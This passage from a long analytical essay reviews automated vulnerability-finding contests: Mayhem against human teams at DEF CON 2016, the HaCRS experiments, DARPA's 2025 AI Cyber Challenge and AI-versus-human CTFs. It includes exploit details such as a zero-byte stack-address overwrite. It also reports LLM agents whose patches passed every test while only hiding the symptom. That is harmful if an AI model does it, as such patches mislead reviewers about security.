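
This was a large change for human players. In a normal attack-and-defence final, teams log in to their own server, replace its programs by hand and attack their opponents directly. *Rise of the Machines* (宋, 2016) estimates that such contests have about six services, which may run on several kinds of processor. In 2016, every program was a DECREE binary for one kind of processor. Teams uploaded their patches and exploits, the referee ran them, and every patch went to all the other teams, as in the machine final.

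The human teams had months to get used to this. Eyre, who played for Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), told Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that players normally learned the rules about 24 hours before the start. The qualifying rounds had also included programs for DECREE. PPP wrote its own analysis tools, including a small fuzzing system that Eyre compared to Mayhem, though it was less extensive.

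宋, who played for b1o0p, a joint team from two Chinese universities, lists similar preparations. Its members had software for comparing a patched binary with the original, rewriting binaries, replaying network traffic and spotting exploits in that traffic. So Mayhem's human opponents had already automated parts of the work.

The organisers relaxed the rule against human help, and some of Mayhem's makers sat with the machine to keep it running. Others played against it, including Tyler, PPP's captain, who had worked on Mayhem for two years and knew the platform's details thoroughly. His teammate Ned had also worked on both sides. PPP won and Mayhem finished last. Some of PPP's advantage may have come from its members' work on Mayhem.

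### What 63 per cent of the winner's score means

Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) published these final scores after the conference.

| Place | Team | Score | Points ahead of Mayhem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 | 41,508 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 26,844 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 25,421 |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 | 21,492 |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 | 19,284 |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 | 12,365 |
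| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 | 8,812 |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 | 8,765 |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 | 6,471 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 5,997 |
| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 | 5,675 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 | 3,273 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 1,946 |
| 14 | 侍 (Samurai) | 73,368 | 1,321 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | – |

Mayhem scored 63 per cent as many points as PPP, but this ratio is a poor measure of their relative skill because teams earned points just for keeping their services running. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the organisers gave the contest the same structure as DARPA's. If they also kept DARPA's formula, an idle team earned 100 points per round for each service that was exploited and 200 for each that wasn't, while the maximum for any team was 400 per service. An idle team whose services were all exploited in every round would still have finished with at least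 a quarter of PPP's score.

Under more ordinary conditions, an idle team could have come close to Mayhem's percentage. Suppose there are two services and nobody can exploit the first. On the second, the best team has a safe copy and exploits seven of its fourteen opponents, including the idle team. In each round the best team scores 200 + 300 = 500 points and the idle team scores 200 + 100 = 300, or 60 per cent as much. By fuzyll's calculation, an idle machine would have scored 96 per cent of the winner's total in DARPA's final, where working exploits were rare.

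The gaps between teams are more informative than the ratios, because subtracting one score from another removes most of the points that every team received. Mayhem finished 1,321 points behind fourteenth place and 12,365 behind sixth, so its score was fairly close to those of the weaker half of the human teams. All of them were far behind PPP, which beat the second-place team by 14,664 points.

These scores come from a replay that Legitimate Business Syndicate ran after the match, and are not the ones teams saw during it. At DEF CON, the group noticed that the referee was not rerunning exploits in later rounds, although the organisers had told some teams that it would. The group corrected this for the replay, which took longer than they expected.

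The replay could repeat the exploits, but it couldn't show how teams would have responded to them. A team that saw an attack stop after one round had little reason to take its service down for a patch. In the replay, the team would have kept losing points to the same attack. The corrected scores are probably fairer than the originals, but they are only an estimate of how the contest would have ended.

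### Eight hard programs instead of 82

One explanation for Mayhem's last place is that the programs at DEF CON were harder than those in the machine final. Tyler told Vamosi that the machine final's programs ranged from easy to perhaps slightly hard, while DEF CON had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. 宋 counts eight challenge sets at DEF CON, which is compatible with Tyler's figure because a challenge set can contain several binaries.

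Having fewer challenge sets probably also hurt Mayhem. The machine final had 82 sets in a little over nine hours, so Mayhem could work on many programs at once and score on those with easy flaws. With only eight sets in a match of roughly 48 hours, a human team could assign several people to one program for a day.

Mayhem had exploited 11 of the 82 sets in the machine final, or 13 per cent. At that rate it would have exploited one of the eight at DEF CON. It would probably have done better in the machine final if it had not broken down halfway through, but the DEF CON programs were harder, so one or two seems a reasonable estimate. On this evidence, Mayhem would have done poorly even if everything else had gone well.

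Walker expected any advantage for the machine to come at the start. He told DARPA that he would watch the first few minutes, before people had time to understand the programs. But Alex Rebert, the leader of Mayhem's team, recalled it doing best in the main part of the competition, when it was second or third from last. If Mayhem's only advantage had been a faster start, it would have done best at the beginning, so something else was probably affecting its results.

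### Swapped senders and receivers

DARPA had kept secret the software that ran its final, because a competitor who found a weakness in it could have cheated. The DEF CON organisers therefore had to write their own version, which was supposed to behave the same way. Tyler told Vamosi that they never really had a chance to test it with Mayhem.

One difference was that the new software swapped the sender and the receiver in the recorded network traffic that each team received. If PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem attacking PPP. PPP's players noticed the swap and read the labels the other way round. Mayhem had no means of noticing it, so it could not make sense of the traffic.

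This was a serious handicap. Rebert said teams get many of their exploits by copying them from the traffic. Tyler thought traffic was especially important for hard programs, where even working out what the program does is difficult.

Rebert spent much of one night changing Mayhem so it could read the traffic. Mayhem then found a few more crashes, which he considered significant because it had found few before. The fix may explain why Mayhem did better later than at the start, though Rebert does not say which night it was.

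The fault could easily have kept Mayhem out of fourteenth place. If DARPA's formula applied, a team with a safe copy of a service earned an extra 200 points for each round in which it exploited all fourteen opponents. Seven such rounds would have closed the 1,321-point gap to fourteenth place. Reaching seventh place would have taken about 45, and catching PPP more than 200. The traffic fault is therefore a good explanation for why Mayhem finished last instead of thirteenth or fourteenth, but a much weaker one for why it finished so far behind the leaders.

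There may have been other faults. Ned remembered several small configuration errors, and had heard that Mayhem solved some problems but had trouble exploiting them. The unexplained fault that had stopped Mayhem the day before may also have persisted.

The people who gave these accounts worked on Mayhem, spoke on a podcast their company produced, and had an interest in blaming the equipment. But Tyler had also seen the swapped labels in the data of PPP, the winning team.

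The traffic fault should count when judging whether Mayhem could play the whole game, though it is reasonable to discount it when judging how well Mayhem could analyse programs. The organisers had changed one detail, and human players who noticed could correct for it in their heads, but Mayhem's maker had to rewrite part of it overnight. Rebert said his team had not designed Mayhem to look for errors in the specification, and that the episode showed the value of having people involved.

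### Brumley's comparison of people and machines

Brumley ran the company behind Mayhem and was PPP's faculty mentor, which put him in an unusual position to compare the two sides. In his 2018 article, he matches three human strengths with three machine strengths.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Precision |
| Intuition | Brute force |
| Creativity | Scalability |

Brumley uses "abstraction" to mean that people can ignore details and think about what a program does overall. A machine tracks every detail, including the exact contents of memory and the result of each branch. People use intuition to pick out code that looks tricky and is worth examining, while a machine can try enormous numbers of possibilities. Brumley thinks the two work well together because a person can choose which part of the code the machine should search.

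His example of creativity is the timing attack, in which an attacker learns something about a secret from how long a program takes to respond. Somebody had to think of this kind of attack before anyone could program a machine to look for it, but the machine can then look for it in every piece of software.

To show the value of scale, Brumley cites Mayhem's earlier trial on Debian programs, which took about five minutes of processor time per program and cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. He contrasts this with Loki, a hacker who played for DEFKOR, the team that came third at DEF CON. Loki won $145,000 at a 2016 competition by breaking into three leading web browsers. The figures aren't really comparable, because prize money is not the cost of the work and most Debian programs are much easier targets than a browser. But they do illustrate why the number of programs matters, since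 a machine that can check thousands of programs cheaply has little opportunity to use this advantage when there are only eight.

The match supports some parts of Brumley's comparison more than others. Scale mattered less because there were fewer programs, and his example of precision comes from the match. His example of creativity has little to do with the match, since the referee accepted only two kinds of proof and did not reward new classes of attack. The table also leaves out the human strength that the traffic fault showed most clearly, the ability to notice that the rules of the game had changed and carry on. Rebert's description of machines as "not very flexible" fits this better than any of the three pairs.

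Ned gave Vamosi a more specific explanation. He said that finding a flaw and building an exploit are largely separate problems, and that the second gets messier as the attacker nears a finished exploit. On an ordinary system, for example, the operating system places memory at random addresses, so an attacker may need one flaw to read an address and a second to use it. People have to work out such combinations before a machine can apply them. This is a plausible account of hacking in general, but the example doesn't explain the DEF CON result because, according to 宋, DECREE did not randomise addresses.

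### The zero byte that PPP gave up on

In the match, Mayhem also exploited a flaw in one program that PPP's best players had found too awkward to use. The flaw let an attacker write a single byte, which could only be zero, outside the space reserved for it. George Hotz, known as the first person to unlock an iPhone, found the flaw for PPP. The team could use it to crash the program but saw no easy way to control the instruction pointer and a second register, as the referee required.

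Hotz was still working on it when PPP saw Mayhem using an exploit for the same flaw against them. Tyler later learned how the exploit worked and explained it to Vamosi. It used the zero to overwrite the lowest byte of an address saved on the stack. An address ending in the hexadecimal digits 5C, for example, would then end in 00 and point 92 bytes lower. As a result, the program restored the wrong variables from the stack. This left it open to a second, different attack, which gave Mayhem control.

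Brumley, apparently describing the same episode, says Mayhem worked out the exploit in a fraction of a second. It had to analyze branches and a program state too complicated for a person to follow.

The episode is striking because Team Shellphish thought that machines were bad at exploits that need careful preparation. But this one suited a machine particularly well, because the crash was already known, the goal was two exact register values, and a machine could test any candidate by running it. PPP's players had judged that the attempt would take too much of their time, but tedium is no obstacle for a machine that can make thousands of guesses.

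### Copied patches and a temporary lead

PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches. Tyler told Vamosi that when the team thought a patch was good, it submitted the patch as its own. PPP saw other teams doing the same.

This is some evidence that the patches were good, since the best team chose to rely on them. But PPP had another reason to choose Mayhem's patches. A patch from a human team might contain a back door, and PPP's members had built Mayhem, so they knew its patches would not. The other teams may have followed PPP. Copying also weakens the comparison between the scores, because some of PPP's points for defence came from Mayhem's work.

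Legitimate Business Syndicate wrote that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times, and Brumley says it was ahead of some of them on two of the three days. Rebert recalls that it was second or third from last, which suggests it was never ahead of many. The downtime for patches may also explain these leads, since it could put a human team behind Mayhem even if Mayhem had not found a single flaw.

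### What one match cannot separate

Hard programs and unreadable traffic would both have left Mayhem with few exploits, so the final score cannot show how much each contributed. It also does not distinguish flaws Mayhem never found from flaws it found but could not exploit. Ned said he still did not know how Mayhem would have done if everything had been equal.

The human results are just as hard to interpret. Team members had skill, months of preparation and their own automated tools, and PPP also had inside knowledge of the platform. The match included no human team without tools for comparison, and it included only one machine. A different machine might have handled the programs better or the traffic worse.

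Part of this could be tested by running Mayhem on the eight challenge sets with the labels the right way round and counting its exploits. The organisers promised to release the programs, the game software and the network recordings, and Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016) lists a download of data from the final. The test would show how much the traffic fault mattered for finding flaws, though the human teams could not respond to any new attacks.

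### Shellphish plays with its machine

Team Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both finals, so its members could play alongside Mechanical Phish at DEF CON. During the contest, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built the component that connected the players to the system, which they describe in their code as "written under fire at DEFCON".

As people explored a program by hand, Mechanical Phish recorded what they typed and used these inputs as starting points for its own fuzzing and symbolic execution. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that this often helped the machine get deep into programs where it would not have found a flaw alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish working from human inputs.

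Nevertheless, the team finished only tenth. The qualifier in May gives a rough idea of how good its members were without the machine. According to CTFtime, a website that records hacking contest results, Shellphish came eighth of 276 teams with 2,752 points, the same score as b1o0p, KaisHack and binja. In August those three finished second, fifth and eighth, all ahead of Shellphish, although Shellphish was the only one of the four with a cyber reasoning system.

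This comparison is crude, because the qualifier was a series of separate puzzles and Shellphish's members had just spent three exhausting months building their machine. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that Mechanical Phish made them much better at the whole contest. Rebert pointed out that a mixed team's result is hard to interpret anyway, because nobody can tell whether its success came from the people or the machine.

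The two findings are compatible. The machine may have found flaws that people would have found an hour later, which would make the team faster without adding many to the total it found. After finding a flaw, the team still had to exploit it, patch its own copy and decide when to do both.

### Human help in a controlled experiment

Members of the team then tested the idea properly with a Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning System (HaCRS). *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes this version of Mechanical Phish, which prompts people for help when its automatic methods stop making progress. The researchers presented it at a major security conference in October 2017.

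They started by observing that some tasks are easy for people but hard for automated tools because they require understanding what a program means. For example, a game may contain code that runs only if the player wins. A person can reach that code by playing the game, but a fuzzer generates inputs without regard to winning, and a solver may be unable to work through the thousands of branches between the first move and the last.

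In most security work, an expert decides what to do and uses tools to help. In HaCRS, the computer chose a program, divided the work into small jobs and sent them to people. Each person had to type input that made the program run code no earlier input had reached. The computer checked this automatically and added successful inputs to the fuzzer's collection.

People saw a short description of the program, examples of earlier sessions and a window for using the program. For a game of rock, paper, scissors, the system might suggest words it had found in the binary and offer a bonus for making the program print "YOU WIN". The researchers avoided technical language so that people with no knowledge of program analysis could take part. These suggestions roughly doubled the number of useful inputs for programs whose behaviour made sense to people, and nearly tripled it for the others.

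Over 300 people with no training took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They produced 21,268 different inputs, and the researchers paid about $2,000 across all their experiments. Five computer science students also tried a random sample of 23 programs.

The researchers used 85 of the 250 programs that DARPA had commissioned, choosing those that people could use by typing text. They compared several combinations of people and tools. In the table, code coverage is the share of a program's code that the inputs caused to run.

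| Method | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people alone | 0 | 47.2% |
| Untrained people and students | 1 | 47.2% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 42.9% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 44.9% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52.4% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53.5% |

Human help increased the number of crashes by about 55 per cent, from 36 to 56. It added 20 crashes whether or not the system also used symbolic execution, and symbolic execution added eight with or without human help. The two therefore seem to have helped with mostly different problems.

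The people working alone reached more of the code than the fuzzer did, but the untrained workers did not crash a single program. They used the programs sensibly, which rarely triggers a flaw. The fuzzer was good at producing the strange inputs that trigger flaws, but it often could not reach the right part of the program. The students caused one crash, by giving a variable a blank name in a small calculating program.

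One program took pizza orders and expected the customer to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52 per cent of its code, while the automatic methods reached 19 per cent. On a simple database, people reached 55.5 per cent and the automatic methods 12.1 per cent, because much of the automatic input consisted of invalid commands.

Another program stored song lyrics and rejected forbidden words. Its flaw appeared only if somebody entered enough words that resembled the forbidden ones without matching them exactly. People guessed from the program's gloomy opening message what sort of words it might reject. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran the fuzzer for an hour from the human inputs, and it found the flaw. It found nothing in an hour from the machine's own inputs, even though both sets of inputs had reached about the same amount of code. Code coverage was therefore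 an imperfect measure of how useful an input would be, although the workers' tasks depended on it.

### How far the HaCRS result extends

The choice of programs favoured people. The researchers classified 75 of the 85 as doing things that a person could readily understand, such as playing a game or storing recipes. Of the six programs that made little intuitive sense and required technical knowledge, fuzzing crashed one, with or without human help. Adding symbolic execution raised the number to three.

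People also had information that the machine could not use, including the program author's description, while the automatic methods started with only the word "fuzz". In DARPA's final, machines received recordings of ordinary requests, which would have shown them much of what the Mechanical Turk workers had to discover. With better starting inputs, the automatic methods might therefore have found some of the 20 extra crashes without human help.

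The experiment also stopped at crashes and did not test whether people could help turn them into exploits, repair programs or decide when a patch was worth its downtime. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggest checking automatic patches as a future job for people, but they left the choice of what to work on entirely to the computer. This made human help cheap and easy to measure, since each worker did a small job that a machine could score. Rebert's overnight repair of Mayhem was a different kind of help because no system had requested it. Mayhem could not have done so, since it had not detected that anything was wrong.

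Work on such combinations continued in a later system, CHECRS (Cognitive Human Extensions for Cyber Reasoning Systems). *A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems*, a talk by its developers, lists planning, awareness of the environment and program analysis among the places where such a system can fail. The developers concluded that the obstacles to automated analysis were still "not a solved problem", though human help offered another way around some of them.

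## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, seven years after the Cyber Grand Challenge final, DARPA began a second contest for cyber reasoning systems. The AI Cyber Challenge ran until 2025, with the health research agency ARPA-H as partner. As in 2016, the rules forbade human help while the systems were competing, but the systems could now use large language models, which are AI programs that write text and code in response to instructions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access to their models.

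DARPA also replaced the specially written binaries with real open-source projects in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The smallest project had about 16,000 lines of code and Wireshark had 4.9 million, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by organisers and finalists. Many of its authors were on the winning team.

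The organisers planted flaws in these projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data. In two-thirds of the scored tasks, a system also received a recent change to the code and had to look only for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed.

| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 challenge sets written for the contest | 48 scored tasks from 24 open-source projects |
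| What the systems received | Binaries | Source code |
| Proof of a flaw | Control of two registers, or four secret bytes | An input that reliably crashes the program |
| Test of a patch | Rivals' exploits, pollers, performance measurements | Functional tests, crashing inputs from all teams and the organisers, human review |
| Price of submitting a good patch | A round of downtime | None |
| Attacks between teams | Yes | No |
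| Length | A little over nine hours | About 143 hours |

### A crash is enough again

Each scored task came with one or more harnesses, small programs that pass input directly to one part of the project. To prove a flaw, a system submitted an input that made a harness crash, and the referee reran the input to check. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the fault had to be in the project, not the harness.

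Most harnesses ran with a sanitizer, an error detector that the compiler builds into the program. A sanitizer would stop the palindrome program as soon as it wrote a 65th byte into the 64-byte space, whether or not the return address was affected. For Java, where such overflows are rare, the detectors checked for other dangerous behaviour, such as running a system command taken from the input. Running out of time or memory could count too.

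This standard was easier to meet than the one in the 2016 final. A system did not have to control a register or learn anything about the memory layout, and the sanitizer often also reported the faulty line of code.

The referee tested patches more strictly. It applied the patch to the source code, rebuilt the project and ran functional tests, including some the teams might never have seen. After the deadline, it gathered every input from the seven teams and the organisers that had triggered the same flaw, and the patch had to stop them all. The security company Trail of Bits, a finalist, wrote in *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rewarded patches that fixed the root cause over those that only blocked one input.

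One team's inputs could therefore defeat another team's patch, but teams could not target a patch because they did not see each other's. They wrote all these inputs for the unpatched program, as in the 2015 qualifier. In the 2016 final, an attacker could download a patch and look for a way around it.

DARPA's guide prohibits "Superman defenses", which are unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example is a program that frees the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that frees memory would stop the crash, but it is not a reasonable repair. The guide also forbids patches that merely stop the detector from finding a flaw. People reviewed the patches after the round to enforce these rules, whereas the organisers in 2016 had wanted a score that never depended on an expert's opinion.

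### Points for speed and accuracy

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both lost value steadily to a minimum of half at the deadline:

value of a patch = 6 × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

A task that involved a code change lasted six hours in the final, so a patch submitted after 45 minutes earned 5.6 of a possible 6 points. A system could earn up to 4 more by correctly stating which patch belonged to which proof. A flaw that it found, patched and matched immediately was worth 12 points, made up of 2 for the crash that proved it, 6 for the patch and 4 for the match.

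The referee then multiplied each task's total by a figure for accuracy:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the system's submissions that were right. As *r* fell, the penalty grew slowly at first. A system that was right nine times in ten lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost 6 per cent.

The formula gave a system no points for not being attacked, so an idle system scored zero. Patching a flaw carried no penalty for downtime, and the score did not depend on whether anyone was attacking the flaw. A patch could also slow the program without losing points, provided the program still passed the tests.

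Systems earned smaller sums for judging whether bug reports were true. Zhang and colleagues counted eight true reports and five false ones. Three teams, including the winner, accepted a report mainly when it matched a crash they had produced themselves. This method could only confirm true reports, since failing to produce a crash does not show that there is no flaw. Teams that asked a language model to judge the reports could answer all 13, and the best of them got ten right.

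### The results of August 2025

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). Team Atlanta, made up of researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and the security company Theori won $1.5 million.

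The table uses the counts of Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches, out of those counted | Spending on computing and language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
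| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Theori would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits, without the accuracy penalty. Two-thirds of its patches counted as wrong, so it lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 points behind.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these, with patches for 11, and said every team found at least one. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. These flaws largely meet Michal Zalewski's call for new bugs in heavily fuzzed real software, because the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source software continuously since 2016. However, the organisers added some projects to the service for the contest, so not all of them had been fuzzed for years.

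DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but this seems to include many repeated proofs of the same flaw, so it is not directly comparable to the hundreds or thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting a bug. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful proof, patch, report assessment or matched set as a task and gives total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw. Dividing total spending by the 54 different flaws that the systems patched, planted or real, gives about $6,600 each, which includes the cost of seven teams duplicating one another's work. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 per correct patch, which may still be a good price.

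### Compared with the semifinal

At the semifinal in August 2024, nearly 40 systems worked on five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. According to DARPA (2024), they found 22 of the planted flaws (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent). They also discovered one real bug, in SQLite.

Between the semifinal and the final a year later, the systems improved mostly at finding flaws. The share of flaws they found more than doubled, while the share of those they patched rose from 68 per cent (15 of 22) to 80 per cent (43 of 54).

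Better systems and better language models probably explain part of this, but the organisers had also changed the test. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes draft scoring in which a patch earned points only alongside the team's own proof. The final round accepted patches without one. It also used the standard OSS-Fuzz layout for all projects, gave teams bigger budgets, and followed three unscored practice rounds. The projects were different too, so the two percentages do not measure progress on the same problems.

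### Inside Atlantis

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many methods side by side and passed promising inputs between them. The team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes separate modules for C, for Java, for both languages together, for patching and for judging bug reports. When a task arrived, a manager program built the project, divided its budget among the modules and started several fuzzers. If a module found a crash, the manager reran it, discarded duplicates, submitted the proof and asked for a patch.

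The fuzzers and the symbolic executor did much the same work as in 2016. The language models mostly helped produce inputs that random changes rarely would. One planted flaw in PDFBox, for example, required a valid PDF containing a certain kind of form. A fuzzer that alters such a file at random usually makes it invalid. A language model can read the source code, work out the format and write a short program that generates suitable files, which the fuzzer then varies. Other models in Atlantis searched the code for suspicious places and tried to write an input that would crash the program directly.

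Atlantis's modules produced 1,003 crashing inputs, of which 118 passed verification. The module that handled both languages supplied 84 of the 118. It combined fuzzing, symbolic execution and language models, and this figure does not separate their contributions.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better indication. After the contest, they ran ordinary fuzzers, without language models, three times on every harness that had a planted flaw, for up to six hours each time.

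| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 |
| Found only by the competing systems | 8 | 14 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 |

Fuzzing alone found three-quarters of the flaws in C code, which were mostly memory errors like those of 2016. The competitors' other methods mattered far more for Java. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the flaws that fuzzing alone missed. They did not test this by switching the models off, but three of the teams used little except basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Only one finalist's system, Atlantis, included symbolic execution, which had got fuzzers past difficult checks in 2016.

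The models were weaker at long exact calculations. The two C flaws that nobody found were in curl, and reaching them required an input that produced the right value after several steps of scrambling or encryption. The models made mistakes in these steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the models' work with tools such as a constraint solver or a small program, which would not make arithmetic mistakes.

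Atlantis wrote patches with several agents, programs in which a language model reads code, proposes a change, tests it and tries again. The team had found that the models needed the relevant parts of the project as input. In one experiment on the web server Nginx, an agent that had not looked up two definitions produced code that compiled in only 5 of 20 attempts. Kim and colleagues report how often the four main agents produced a patch that passed the automatic tests.

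| Agent | Flaws from the third practice round | Flaws in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 34 of 34 | 27 of 37 |
| MultiRetrieval | 33 of 34 | 29 of 36 |
| PRISM | 33 of 34 | 29 of 39 |
| Martian | 30 of 34 | 20 of 41 |

Mechanical Phish's patches had also done much worse in the final than in testing. Team Atlanta had some warning, because Martian had already managed only 6 of 22 on a harder set. Running several agents reduced the effect of such failures, since one often succeeded where another failed.

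### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often patches that pass every automatic test are wrong. They gave the organisers' proofs for all 63 planted flaws to MultiRetrieval, an agent from Atlantis, and to Claude Code, a general programming agent made by Anthropic. Two experts then read the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 patches (46 per cent) and 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 per cent) to be wrong.

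Some of these patches removed only the symptom. When a flaw made a program loop forever, an agent might add a fixed limit on repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches blocked one route to a flaw but left another open. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another, in a library for unpacking archives, rewrote links between files when it should only have checked that they were safe. In the proxy program Shadowsocks, one extra instruction made part of the encoding code unreachable. None of the functional tests covered these cases.

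The patches that scored well in 2015 by turning crashes into clean exits exploited the same weakness, but they were crude enough that a reader would have spotted them at once. The newer patches are harder to detect because they look like ordinary repairs. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in language model fees, and a person took about a week to check them.

The more accurate finalists did better than the two agents. About 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits' counted as wrong. Their systems tested patches against several crashing inputs and had a language model review earlier attempts. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, and all 11 of its patches were correct, though that is a small number. The comparison isn't exact, because the finalists mostly patched flaws they had proved, which may have been the easier ones.

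These error rates are for models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the models of early 2026 as strikingly better at finding and repairing bugs. But better models don't make the tests more thorough, so someone still has to read the patches to learn how many are wrong.

### Systems that stopped working

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between the scores to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well until the third and fourth of the final's seven phases, when their scores almost stopped rising. The most likely cause is Wireshark, which has 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each. Building them all takes roughly a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that doesn't manage its disks carefully. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, almost as many as the winner, but finished sixth because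 it lost most of its points for patches to a bug in its submission software.

Atlantis had failures too. Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, contained seven planted flaws, but Atlantis did nothing on any of the library's tasks while continuing to signal that it was running. It also failed to patch a Wireshark flaw for which building the project used up most of the 30 minutes it allowed for a patch. One of its agents later patched this flaw in the laboratory.

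Ordinary methods would have performed well if the systems had kept running. In the laboratory, MultiRetrieval and Claude Code together correctly patched 36 of the 63 planted flaws, including nine that all seven finalists missed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had lost points to similar failures nine years earlier. The 2025 practice rounds were far longer than those of 2016, but they did not expose all such faults.

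### Easier rules and better machines

By 2025, DARPA had removed several of the difficulties that kept Mechanical Phish from winning the 2016 final. Mechanical Phish never turned most of its exploitable crashes into exploits, but under the 2025 rules the crashes would have been enough. Patches no longer caused downtime, and a system that had the source code could change a line and recompile instead of rewriting a binary. The 2025 systems also did not have to detect attacks, avoid back doors in rivals' patches or protect their analysis tools from sabotage. Their results therefore provide little evidence of whether machines had become better at these tasks.

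Working on software that people use, without DECREE's simplifications, was a real advance. In 2025 Team Shellphish's new system and its rivals found flaws in it and often repaired them by changing the source code.

The harnesses still simplified the problem in some of the ways DECREE had. Somebody had already chosen which part of a project to test, written the code to feed it input and made sure the project would build. The final included five tasks without harnesses, but DARPA treated them as research and gave no points for them. Zhang and colleagues propose that future contests require systems to write their own harnesses and handle unfamiliar build procedures, and perhaps let them attack each other's patches again.

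## AI agents against human teams and on whole attacks, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, agents built on language models have competed with people in several public contests. These contests can help show whether machines have closed the gap with human teams seen at DEF CON in 2016. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could not show this because it had no human teams.

Most of these contests used the jeopardy format, in which teams solve separate puzzles and a server checks each flag as soon as they submit it. Good results are therefore better evidence of skill at checkable subtasks than at whole tasks.

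### 19 puzzles out of 20

In March 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one of the 20 puzzles. The AI agents played without human help. Four of them solved 19 puzzles, and the highest-placed, CAI, came 20th.

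The organisers had made the contest easy for agents to enter. Every puzzle involved either cryptography or working out what a compiled program does, and an agent could solve it without connecting to another machine. Palisade set the difficulty so that an older Palisade agent would solve about half the puzzles, and that agent solved 14.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an account by CAI's makers, says that CAI was sixth overall after three hours, when they paused it. It had only one puzzle left, which no agent ever solved. About 14 per cent of the human teams, or some 21, solved it, and that is close to the 19 teams that finished above CAI. So CAI probably fell from sixth to 20th because human teams kept working and solved the last puzzle.

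A week later, agents did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger Hack The Box contest with 62 puzzles of many kinds and 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Palisade had not designed its agents' software to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required, so their low scores partly reflect missing tools.

From this contest, Petrov and Volkov estimate that agents could solve half of the puzzles that took the median participant about an hour. They timed participants from first opening a puzzle to submitting the flag. This includes any breaks, so the actual work may have taken less time.

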